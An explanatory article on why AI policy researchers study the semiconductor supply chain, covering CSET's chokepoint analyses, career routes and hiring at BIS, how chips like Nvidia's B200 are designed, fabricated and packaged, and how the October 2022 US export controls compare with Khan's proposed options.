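# Learning the semiconductor supply chain for AI chip policy work

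## Why are AI policy researchers advised to study how chips are made?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors specialised for the calculations these systems perform in large numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are another. Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University told the Associated Press that there is no completely agreed definition of an AI chip, which makes it harder to write laws about them.

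An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence to send an item, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods from commercial aircraft to semiconductors. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) puts its staff at 500. In 2022 the bureau helped coordinate sanctions on Russia and, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Spreadsheets vs Smugglers*, took on new controls on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to entities in China.

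Compute governance means governing AI by controlling, monitoring or allocating the computing power it needs, and its most familiar tool is export controls on chips. People who want to work in this field are often advised to learn how the industry designs and makes chips. The usual model for such work is a series of reports that Saif Khan, a lawyer with two degrees in physics, wrote with colleagues at CSET between 2019 and 2021.

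### The argument for chips as a point of control

Khan and Alexander Mann's April 2020 report for CSET, *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, starts from the premise that controls should focus on hardware because general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets. Programs and published methods are easy to copy and hard to recall, whereas chips have to be manufactured and shipped. In *AI hardware*, an 80,000 Hours career review for people who want to reduce the risks of AI, Erich Grunewald adds that chips are quantifiable and come from a concentrated supply chain. The premise holds for open software and published research. It is weaker for the trained weights of a leading model (the numbers that encode what it has learned), since a company can keep those secret and a government could license their export. But one leak would undo such a control, because stolen weights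 can be copied many times, whereas smuggling a chip provides only that chip.

AI chips give policymakers leverage only if developers can't make do with ordinary chips. Khan and Mann estimated that the same AI application can cost tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips, and concluded that a developer could hardly stay at the frontier without state-of-the-art AI chips. But a government that cares little about cost can buy more of the worse chips and run them for longer. An Epoch AI analysis cited in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributed about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, about 33% to longer training runs, and only about 27% to better chips. A control that caps the quality of chips but not their number would therefore miss much of what drives that growth. Grunewald also conceded that data could become a tighter bottleneck than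 compute, or that a sudden improvement in algorithms could let developers manage with little compute, but he thought it very likely that cost-effective compute would remain vital for at least five years.

The next step in the argument is that chip production is concentrated in a few countries. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, reported that only two firms, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, then manufactured chips of the newest generation, and that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90% of the market for the machines used in chip factories. Production is concentrated because a leading factory costs more than $10 billion, so few firms can run one at a profit. This part of the argument is the best documented, but it also goes out of date fastest. Khan and Mann themselves warned that the advantage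 could disappear.

The United States also does not hold this advantage alone. Dutch and Japanese companies sell the most important machines, which are used for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. Khan (2021) writes in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that when the United States restricted satellite exports on its own, producers elsewhere began building satellites for the customers American firms could no longer serve.

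The case for technical study begins with the need to decide which of the supply chain's thousand-odd steps to control. In China Tech Threat's *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage*, Khan says policymakers need a deep understanding of export regulations, the relevant technologies and supply chains, so that controls hit their targets and do little other damage. A note in his 2021 brief describes how a careless rule on atomic layer etching, which removes material from a wafer in extremely thin layers, would cause American vendors to lose sales to AMEC, a Chinese firm. The technique seemed a good target because only the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom supplied tools for it. But while some vendors sell it as a separate machine, others build it into a broader product, the reactive ion etching tool, and AMEC already made advanced versions of that tool. Khan preferred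 that vendors split the two products.

Khan also gave general criteria for judging how robust a chokepoint is. He used the term for an item that advanced chipmaking requires and that only the United States and its allies produce. A robust chokepoint is tangible, expensive, hard to copy, dependent on engineers' unwritten know-how, and made by few suppliers. Lithography machines meet all these criteria. Electronic design automation (EDA) software, which is used to design chips, came only from American firms but is not tangible, and Khan treated controls on its use by Chinese chip designers as a backup option.

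Engineers in the industry know far more about how chips are made than policy researchers ever will, but they work for companies with sales at stake. China Tech Threat quotes the finance chief of Lam Research, an American equipment maker, saying that Chinese demand "has to be satisfied by somebody". Policy therefore needs people who understand the machines and do not sell them. This does not establish how many such people it needs, or that ignorance is the main thing holding policy back. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) attributes BIS's struggles with chip exports to licensing bottlenecks, departing staff and a lack of policy direction. Better technical knowledge would solve at most a small part of those problems.

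### How a set of policy reports became career advice

CSET opened in early 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the launch for the foundation in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence community. In its grant write-up, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation reasoned that governments would face more and more decisions about AI and would make them better with good technical advice. It was also concerned that it might be too early to give useful advice on so young a subject, and that a think tank drawing attention to AI as a security matter might bring on regulation too early.

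Khan's first brief on chips, CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (December 2019), identified lithography equipment as the main constraint on China's chipmaking and proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan control it together. The April 2020 report with Mann explained why AI needs leading-edge chips. In the same month, Khan and Carrick Flynn made the foreign-policy case for keeping China reliant on imported chips by withholding the machines needed to make them. In January 2021, Khan, Mann and Dahlia Peterson examined each part of the industry in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* to find where the United States and its allies had the most leverage. Its companion, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, turned the findings into a decision tree of possible controls. In the 2021 brief, Khan recommended that the allies broadly permit chip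 exports to China for peaceful commercial uses and restrict sales where the chips would serve the Chinese military or surveillance.

These works analyze policy and contain no career advice, but other people drew some from their example. One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare staff and students for key roles in the policy community. Several of its scholars moved into government, and CSET announced that Matheny and Tarun Chhabra had joined the Biden administration. By then 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, had put AI hardware on a list of promising fields and linked to a CSET brief as reading for anyone who wanted to advise policymakers on chips.

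A graduate student working near quantum computing hardware followed that link, spent about 100 hours on the question, and in January 2021 posted *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?* on an online forum. The student was struck that CSET could name the companies involved and the class of equipment to target, and that doing so took a fairly deep understanding of the hardware. A researcher trying to forecast hardware progress replied that such experts were scarce. Those the researcher could reach mostly had very specific, near-term knowledge and little time to spare.

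### What the career review recommends

Mapping the supply chain, as Khan did, is only one item on Grunewald's list of useful work. Hardware experts could also forecast AI progress, for example by estimating how quickly the cost-effectiveness of AI chips doubles. They could devise ways to monitor large training runs, judge whether controls built into chips are feasible, or build prototypes of new security features. Others might study how to limit compute to responsible actors or how compute governance fits into geopolitics. There is work in government and industry, and there may one day be work at outside firms that audit compute use. Engineers can also stay in ordinary jobs and answer researchers' questions.

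The tasks require quite different expertise. Building a security prototype takes knowledge of cryptography and chip design, while mapping suppliers takes knowledge of manufacturing and markets. Grunewald thinks the scarcest expertise for nearly all of these tasks is slow to acquire. A governance researcher can pick up some hardware knowledge on the side, but the most useful kind comes only after some years of studying or working with hardware.

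His advice on routes depends on where a person starts:

- People who already have the expertise can apply for policy fellowships and research assistant posts, and some can move straight into senior policy roles, especially if they know something about AI governance.
- Graduates with a relevant degree and no work experience should consider a few years in industry, ideally on AI hardware at a company like Nvidia, or perhaps in academia.
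- Those with neither get a cooler answer. Grunewald is unsure whether hardware is the best field for them unless it particularly excites them or suits them. Industry jobs typically require an undergraduate degree in computer engineering, perhaps a master's as well, and the coursework demands strong maths and science.

The employers he names are mostly Washington think tanks: CSET, the Center for a New American Security, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and RAND. He adds that some of the highest-impact jobs may be at AI companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic.

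Grunewald acknowledges that the work could do harm. Denying compute to some actors may raise geopolitical tension or concentrate power. Better or cheaper chips speed up AI, so an engineer who spends five years at a chip designer to gain experience may add to the problem in the meantime. Monitoring schemes can invade privacy, and bad actors could exploit them. People who go into industry to learn may also find it hard to leave for lower pay, so he suggests that they save more than usual or commit to donating what they earn above a threshold.

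In mid-2023, he estimated from asking around that the field had 3 to 12 full-time equivalents forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware and 10 to 20 working on other compute governance projects. The estimate, now out of date, counted only people whose motive was to reduce existential risk. The researchers he spoke to reported a strong need for experts, but he was less sure whether the need would last five years or whether many more people would be required to fill it.

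### The desk-research route

Khan's own career doesn't fit any of those routes well. He has bachelor's and master's degrees in physics and a law degree. According to ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory where he later taught, he worked as an intellectual property lawyer at several technology companies, including Hewlett-Packard. His published biographies mention no job in chip design or in a fab (a chip factory).

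The endnotes to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* show how he made up for that. He used the World Fab Forecast (an industry database of chip factories), United Nations trade statistics, consultants' reports, trade magazines such as *Semiconductor Engineering* and *EE Times*, the reference site WikiChip, and comments that Lam Research and the industry's trade association had filed with regulators. He also thanked twelve people for discussions and comments, including Douglas Fuller, a scholar of the Chinese chip industry. An outsider with patience, a research budget and good colleagues could get nearly all of this.

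The method has limits. Working from published capacity figures for SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, Khan and Flynn could say only that much of its most advanced capacity was aspirational and that the true figure was probably lower. An engineer who had worked with SMIC's production lines might have known the true figure. Physics degrees and some years in technology companies are also better preparation than most lawyers have. Still, people usually treat the CSET reports as the model, and their lead author produced them without the years of hardware work that Grunewald thinks most useful.

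After serving on the National Security Council and advising the Commerce Secretary, Khan left government and returned to the same kind of research. He is now a fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP's page *Saif Khan* lists papers from October and December 2025 on whether the United States should sell two generations of Nvidia chips, Blackwell and Hopper, to China.

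Nikita Lalwani is another lawyer who has worked on chips at a high level. According to her biography at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, she clerked for a federal appeals judge, then covered semiconductors and export controls at the National Security Council. She also helped set up the Commerce Department office that administers $39 billion in chip manufacturing incentives. These two careers show that people without engineering degrees can enter the field, but they are weak evidence that the route is reliable, because we don't know how many others tried it.

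### Who is hiring

Grunewald could not yet tell whether the US government would want to hire hardware experts directly, but it now does. BIS advertised for general engineers from February 23 to March 2, 2026, at $121,785 to $197,200 a year, according to FederalGovernmentJobs.us' *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC* (2026). On USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, the bureau describes a more senior version of the post, in which the engineer analyses the technical specifications of computing chips and chipmaking equipment, works through licence applications, and represents the bureau at meetings with other agencies. BIS is filling these posts under direct-hire authority, which lets it skip the usual competitive ranking of candidates.

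Grunewald's route suits these jobs better than Khan's. Applicants need US citizenship, a top-secret clearance, and an engineering degree or its equivalent. A physics graduate can qualify, for instance with a year of supervised professional engineering or enough of the specified courses. For a less senior opening on USAJOBS, BIS also asks for a year spent applying engineering experience to policy in areas such as semiconductor manufacturing, lasers or AI. Someone who had only read the CSET reports would not pass the initial screening.

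The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants more technical staff than it has. In June 2025 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended a request for $303 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that $6 million of this would go towards specialised engineers and technical experts. For 2027 BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that this request includes 38 specialised engineers to make licensing determinations and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases. The request also includes 290 more enforcement agents, so by its own estimate the bureau needs more additional investigators than engineers.

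BIS had $235 million for 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, well below what Kessler had requested. Outsiders can't easily tell how many engineers the bureau will need over the longer run, and the bureau may not know either. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the bureau's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024 without a long-term workforce plan.

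Fellowships are the more realistic way in for people who are not engineers. The largest opening of 2026 was probably the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for the 2027 cohort. Junior fellows receive a base salary of $78,000, fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000. Past fellows have worked at the Commerce Department and on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Applicants need no policy experience, but they generally need to show expertise in their technology, and deep self-study can count towards it. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time policy or government roles, though a programme that selects its fellows carefully would have a high placement rate anyway. Applications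 closed on August 30.

Horizon covers several fields, including AI and biotechnology. Programmes devoted to chips are fewer and smaller. The Pacific Forum's *Fellowships Program* includes a 12-month fellowship on policies affecting India's semiconductor industry. *Education and Workforce Development*, a page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, advertises one to three years of work on semiconductor research policy at NIST, the US standards agency.

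Policy organizations compete for trained people mostly with chip companies. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes a significant talent shortage in the US semiconductor industry, worst in hardware design, which is among the skills Grunewald would like to see in policy. A chip designer who moves to Washington is leaving an industry where their skills are in high demand. The shortage also makes chip design a safe skill to learn, since someone who tries policy and dislikes it can return to industry.

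Someone with a law or history degree has to compete on written work. Jarom Gordon, in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* in June 2026, advises newcomers to put real effort into one or two strong pieces of the kind they would write in the job they want. For a think tank, that usually means a policy brief or a blog post, and almost every policy employer values a memo that explains a complicated issue and presents options. He also recommends talking one-on-one with people two or three years further along, who tend to know which offices are about to hire.

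## What does a researcher need to know about how AI chips are made?

A policy researcher needs to know what each machine in a chip factory does, who sells it and how hard it would be to replace. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU released in 2024, is a convenient chip to follow through the manufacturing process.

### Design

Nvidia is an American company that designs chips but owns no fab. Its engineers start with a specification of what the chip has to do in the system that will use it. In logic design they turn the specification into a model of connected circuits, and in physical design they decide where each transistor and wire will go. They also simulate the chip and check the design for errors before manufacturing begins. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimates that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer.

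Engineers drew circuits by hand until the 1970s, but a modern chip has billions of transistors, so they now rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software. The leading EDA vendors, Synopsys and Cadence, are both American. Chip designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core IP, from firms such as Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner. In 2021 Khan, Mann and Peterson rated Huawei's Ascend 910 as competitive with the leading AI chips, but noted that Huawei's designs used Arm's core IP.

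Each chip design is made for one manufacturing process. The foundry gives its customers a design kit with the rules for what its machines can make, and a designer who changes foundries has to redo much of the physical layout. Losing access to a foundry therefore delays a designer even when another foundry has room.

### Fabrication

Nvidia sends its design files to TSMC, which in 2024 had over 60% of the world's contract chipmaking and 90% of advanced chipmaking, according to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*. TSMC makes the chips on wafers, discs of very pure silicon 300 mm across that come mostly from Japanese firms such as Shin-Etsu and Sumco. It also needs photomasks, transparent plates that carry the circuit pattern. Electron-beam machines, mostly from NuFlare and JEOL in Japan, draw the pattern on the masks. They are very precise but too slow to draw chips in bulk.

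The fab then builds up the chip one layer at a time:

1. Deposition tools coat the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or silicon. Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) and ASM International (Netherlands) lead this market.
2. A machine called a track, usually from Tokyo Electron, spreads a light-sensitive chemical, photoresist, over the film.
3. A lithography machine from ASML (Netherlands) or Nikon (Japan) shines light through the photomask. The track then dissolves the parts of the photoresist that the light has hit.
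4. Etching tools, mainly from Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, carve the exposed pattern into the film, and cleaning tools strip off the remaining photoresist. In some steps an ion implanter instead drives atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Applied Materials and Axcelis, also American, lead in implanters.
5. A polishing tool flattens the surface for the next layer, a step called chemical mechanical planarization (CMP). Applied Materials is the largest supplier.
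6. Inspection tools, above all from KLA (United States), look for defects throughout.

A chip may need dozens of layers, first for the transistors and then for the wires that join them, and making these layers takes hundreds of steps. Yield, the share of chips that work, depends on nearly every step. If each of 500 steps ruined only one chip in a thousand, about 61% of the chips would work. This is why a company can buy the same machines as TSMC and still make far fewer good chips.

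Firms describe a fab's technology by its node, such as 7 nm. The smallest feature on a 130 nm chip was 130 nm across, but for more than a decade the number has been a marketing label for a generation of denser chips. In 2021, Intel's 10 nm chips were comparable to TSMC's 7 nm chips, so a rule written in nanometres needs to define what the number means.

### How the two kinds of lithography differ

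The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

smallest line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k is a factor that fabs can reduce to about 0.28. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. They use immersion lithography, in which a layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises the aperture to 1.35. At a k of 0.28, this gives lines of about 40 nm. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light with an aperture of 0.33, which gives lines of about 11 nm at the same k.

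The shorter wavelength makes the machine much harder to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. Only ASML makes these machines, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC all invested in the company to support the research.

A fab without EUV can get below 40 nm by building one layer in several passes. The simplest method splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another method, the fab prints coarse lines, deposits a film on their sides, and removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each line. Doing this twice divides the spacing by four.

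Each pass adds deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection, and often another mask and another exposure in the lithography machine. The second pattern must also align with the first to within a few nanometres, or wires will touch where they should not. On the assumption used above, 100 extra steps would lower the yield from 61% to 55%, before counting any losses from misalignment. Khan, Mann and Peterson listed 7 nm as the limit for immersion DUV and 5 nm for EUV. The DUV limit applies to economical mass production, so a manufacturer that can accept the higher cost and wasted wafers can go below it.

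### Memory and packaging

The B200's processor would sit idle much of the time waiting for data if it used ordinary memory, so it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM by stacking several dies (individual chips cut from a wafer) of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and connecting them with wires that run vertically through the silicon. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

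After fabrication, manufacturers cut the wafer into dies, test them and package the good ones. For most chips, packaging adds little more than a protective case and connectors. The work is labour-intensive, and companies moved much of it to developing countries long ago. The largest contractors include ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China.

Memory and logic require different manufacturing processes, so no fab can put both on one piece of silicon. An AI chip therefore has to connect separate logic dies and HBM stacks, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* notes that conventional packaging can't fit in enough connections. TSMC instead sets the dies and stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. It calls this technique CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

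Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of the finished part. HBM costs $2,900 and packaging $1,100, while the logic dies account for less than 15% of the total. These are estimates from public reporting, teardowns and company disclosures, but they could be off by a fair amount and memory would still cost more than logic. Server makers then mount the chips on boards. Nvidia's NVL72 system puts 72 of them in one rack, which gives off 120 kW of heat and needs liquid cooling. Data-centre operators link the racks into larger clusters.

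### Mapping the industry

To map the industry for their January 2021 report, Khan, Mann and Peterson divided it into segments and estimated how much of a chip's total value each segment adds. They then estimated each country's share of each segment, counting a company's sales towards the country of its headquarters. Multiplying the two shares and adding up the results gives a country's share of the whole chain. Their figures, mostly for 2019, give this result for the United States:

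| Segment | Share of total value (%) | US share of segment (%) | US contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 38.4 | 33 | 12.67 |
| Design | 29.8 | 47 | 14.01 |
| Fab tools | 14.9 | 44 | 6.56 |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6 | 28 | 2.69 |
| Wafers | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Assembly, testing and packaging tools | 2.4 | 23 | 0.55 |
| EDA | 1.5 | 96 | 1.44 |
| Core IP | 0.9 | 52 | 0.47 |
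| Total | 100 | | 38.4 |

The published total is 39%. Rounding probably explains the gap, since the unrounded sum would only have to reach 38.5%. The same calculation for China gives the published figure of 6%.

American companies had 33% of fabrication when counted by headquarters, but plants on American soil made only 12% of the world's chips in 2021, according to the Stanford review. A researcher needs figures by plant location to assess the risk from an earthquake or a blockade, but usually needs figures by headquarters to work out which government can give orders to a supplier.

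Neither shows where the leverage is. Leverage depends on what stops when a supplier withdraws, and for how long, whereas value measures what customers pay for a segment. EDA added only 1.5% of the value, less than wafers did, yet American firms had 96% of the EDA segment and nobody can design a modern chip without it. EUV machines brought in $3.1 billion in 2019, under 1% of that year's $412 billion in chip sales, but the most advanced fabs can't operate without them.

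For that reason the 2021 report also rated China's ability to make each item, on a scale from high to minimal, and looked for chokepoints where that ability was low or worse. Lithography came first, followed by items such as advanced inspection tools and photoresists. A monopoly alone did not make an item a chokepoint. American firms were the only makers of the machines that mark wafers with identifiers, but the report judged that other countries, including China, could readily build such simple machines. Market data can't show how quickly someone could copy a product, so this is the judgement that takes technical knowledge.

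### The case that old chips cost too much

The claim that developers can't make do with older chips is based on a cost model in CSET's *AI Chips* report. Roughly, the model adds the cost of producing a chip to the cost of running it and divides by the number of calculations the chip performs. Newer chips have smaller transistors, which are faster and use less energy. AI chips are faster and more efficient still because they do many calculations in parallel, at low precision, with memory close by.

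Khan (2020) estimates in *Why AI Chips Matter* that a state-of-the-art chip (16 nm or below) is at least 10 times as cost-effective as a similar chip made with old technology, assuming both are used for three years. For training, a specialised design is another 10 to 1,000 times better than a general-purpose processor (CPU), which gives a combined gain of 100 to 10,000 times. But a developer who loses access to new AI chips will normally turn to older AI chips rather than old CPUs, so the tenfold figure is the relevant one for most export controls.

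The report also equated a thousandfold gain in efficiency with 26 years of progress in CPUs. A thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings, which implies one doubling every 2.6 years. At the traditional Moore's Law pace of one doubling every two years, the same gain would take 20 years. The report's longer estimate is consistent with its view that Moore's Law was slowing.

Newer figures support some of this. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that Nvidia's H100 (2022) cost six times as much as its P100 (2016) but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Some of that gain came from lower-precision arithmetic rather than better fabs. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers makes it about eight times faster, and a designer could make that change on an older node too. Epoch AI thinks this source of gains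 is nearly used up.

Electricity costs matter less to the argument now than they did in 2020. A B200 draws about a kilowatt. Running one nonstop for three years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $2,100, while Epoch AI's cost and margin estimates imply a price of around $32,000 for the chip. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, so the same work on A100s would take about $4,200 more in electricity. That difference is too small to justify scrapping A100s that someone already owns. A developer starting with no chips would be worse off using A100s, because it would need many more chips, with the buildings, networking and power connections to match.

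Rental prices support the same conclusion. The CNAS paper reports that an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier. Old chips keep their value when chips are scarce, which a model based only on costs won't predict.

### What has changed since 2019

Memory sales have grown most. DRAM and flash storage made up about a quarter of chip sales in 2019. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, puts memory at 27% in 2025 and forecasts 54% for 2026, when it expects total chip sales to double to $1.6 trillion. EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports a later forecast of $1.8 trillion for 2026 from WSTS, the industry's statistics body. Much of the growth comes from higher prices. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025.

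These prices show again that the value of a supplier's sales is a poor measure of its leverage. SEMI, an industry association, reports that sales of fab equipment came to $116.9 billion in 2025 and expects them to reach $143.9 billion in 2026. As a share of chip sales, using Gartner's totals, that is a fall from about 14% to 9%, yet no chipmaker has become less dependent on ASML in the meantime.

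HBM, by contrast, has become more valuable and more important. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic dies stayed near 13 or 14%. The 2021 table had no separate line for HBM, and the report it comes from predicted that memory design would stop being a major chokepoint, because memory chips were easier to produce than logic and sold mainly on price. That was reasonable for ordinary memory, but HBM is much harder to make. The report was more accurate about packaging, which it described as a growing limit on chip performance even though it had historically been low-value work.

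A chokepoint also differs from a bottleneck, which is whatever currently limits total output. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but there was hardly anyone left to outbid for HBM. By 2026 logic was scarce too. The CNAS paper describes TSMC's 3 nm lines as running at or above full capacity, and a new fab takes two to four years to build. EDA software is a chokepoint but doesn't limit anyone's output as long as the vendors keep selling it.

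Chinese firms' share of the chipmaking equipment market grew unevenly between 2019 and 2024, according to CSET. It rose from 2% to 7% in deposition tools, from under 3% to almost 9% in etching and cleaning, and by 8 percentage points in chemical mechanical planarization (CMP). It barely grew in lithography, where the Netherlands, home to ASML, held 79% of the market. The gains in deposition came in less demanding tools. Chinese firms still had under 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition tools, which build films one layer of atoms at a time and are required for the most advanced nodes. CSET warns that sales figures lag behind technical progress and omit tools that a company builds for its own use.

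### Keeping the map current

The *Supply Chain Explorer*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), is the closest thing to a live version of the 2021 map. The free tool lets users click through the stages of production to see which countries and companies supply each input. The July 2025 update replaced most of the 2019 data with 2024 data and added market shares for individual companies. Some inputs still have figures from 2019 or 2022, so researchers need to check the date of each figure.

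The Explorer also highlights concentrated markets, with the darkest shade for inputs where one country has more than 75% of the market. This is a quick way to find possible chokepoints, but a concentrated market isn't necessarily one. American firms have 86% of the market for physical vapor deposition, a way of coating wafers with metal, so it counts as more concentrated than lithography. Yet the Chinese company NAURA increased its share of that market from 1% to 10% in five years.

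Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks how much the four large American designers spend on HBM, packaging and logic for AI chips. It leaves out servers, networking and buildings. WSTS publishes data and forecasts for chip sales, and SEMI does the same for equipment sales. TechInsights, whose database supplies most of the Explorer's equipment figures, updates its market share data every quarter.

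## How did this knowledge shape the US export controls of October 2022?

In October 2022, BIS adopted controls close to several options in Khan's 2021 brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. It also went against his advice by cutting off commercial buyers in China from leading AI chips and by acting before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join.

### Khan's options

Khan wanted China to keep importing its advanced chips, because a supplier can refuse to sell for uses such as nuclear weapons design or mass surveillance. He arranged his options under three goals:

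- Slow the building of fabs. Governments could control lithography machines only (option 1A), other chipmaking tools only (1B) or both (1C). They could also control photomasks, photoresists and mask-making machines (2), or stop EDA vendors from supporting advanced Chinese fabs (3).
- Slow the improvement of chip design. Governments could withhold EDA software (4A) and design IP (4B) from Chinese chip designers, and keep foundries' design kits from Chinese EDA firms (5).
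- Control access to chips. Governments could control chips directly (6A), chips made abroad with American or allied equipment or software (6B), chips made abroad with American or British design IP (6C), design IP sent to China (7), and large purchases of cloud computing (8).

Controls on fabs took priority over controls on chip design software, which would reduce American vendors' sales and which Chinese firms could evade by pirating the software. The simplest way to control fabs was to restrict only lithography machines. Each machine serves a limited range of nodes, and a fab that can't get one has little reason to buy the tools that go with it. But the Netherlands might refuse to cooperate. The US could restrict other tools without the Dutch, but those controls would probably lose their effect sooner because Chinese toolmakers had better prospects of making those tools themselves. Restricting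 both had a diplomatic advantage, because the Dutch and Japanese might be more willing to give up sales if American firms did too.

Khan also compared possible cutoffs. With a 28 nm cutoff, the chips China could still make would cost about 13 times as much for the same work as 5 nm chips, then the newest, but toolmakers would lose access to a Chinese market he put at $7.5 billion for 2021. With a 16 nm cutoff, the chips would cost five times as much and the market at stake would be $1.1 billion. He thought either cutoff could work for years, but that a 5 nm cutoff would do too little. At any cutoff, he wanted officials to deny licences to Chinese fabs by default, because officers who judged each case separately typically approved them. He suggested exempting fabs in China owned by American and allied firms.

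He was more permissive about chips themselves. He would have kept them from the military and supercomputing centres, but not from private Chinese buyers, who spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips. That was far more than the $15 billion a year China gave its own industry in subsidies, and it helped pay for the lead he wanted to protect. For AI chips, he wanted sellers to report who bought them and how many, and governments to add narrow controls on buyers who turned out to be developing AI unsafely or for military use.

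### The rule of October 7, 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the new controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from October 7. Exporters now needed a licence to send China any chip above a set level of performance, or any computer containing one. They also needed a licence for a wider range of chips and computers if they knew the goods would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. Without the volume limit, a company's separate data centres could together count as one supercomputer.

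For manufacturing, BIS set a threshold for each type of chip. An exporter needed a licence to send anything subject to US export rules to a fab in China that made any of these:

- logic chips at a 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the wafer instead of lying flat
- NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more
- DRAM with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nm or less

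A fab could rename its process to get around a limit written only in nanometres, but it would find it much harder to disguise the shape of a transistor or the number of layers in a memory chip. The 16 nm logic threshold matches one of Khan's cutoffs, but others could have chosen it because the industry changed transistor designs at roughly that point. Khan compared cutoffs for logic chips, not memory, so officials must have worked out the memory limits some other way.

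BIS also listed eleven kinds of deposition tool that needed a licence for export to anywhere in China. One entry covered machines that can deposit a layer of cobalt no more than 10 nm thick on top of copper or cobalt wiring. Khan had suggested broad categories, such as atomic layer etching tools, ion implanters and inspection tools. BIS presumably had help from people who knew the manufacturing processes in much more detail. Another provision covered goods that would help China build its own chipmaking equipment.

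None of Khan's numbered options resembles the limits on US persons. An American citizen or company now needed a licence to ship, help ship or service equipment for a fab past the thresholds, even if the equipment was foreign and outside US export rules. The law already let BIS control American support for foreign weapons programmes, but generally only where the person knew of the connection. BIS argued that such knowledge was hard to obtain because China's policy of military-civil fusion ties commercial technology to the armed forces. Chipmaking tools need regular servicing by their vendors' engineers, so the limits could hamper a production line that already had its machines. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), Estevez, who then headed BIS, said he was after people who made decisions or worked on the advanced lines, not the billing clerk.

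### The foreign direct product rule

US export controls traditionally apply to goods that leave the United States or contain enough controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The United States first used the rule against China by targeting Huawei, which designed its own phone processors and had TSMC make them, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

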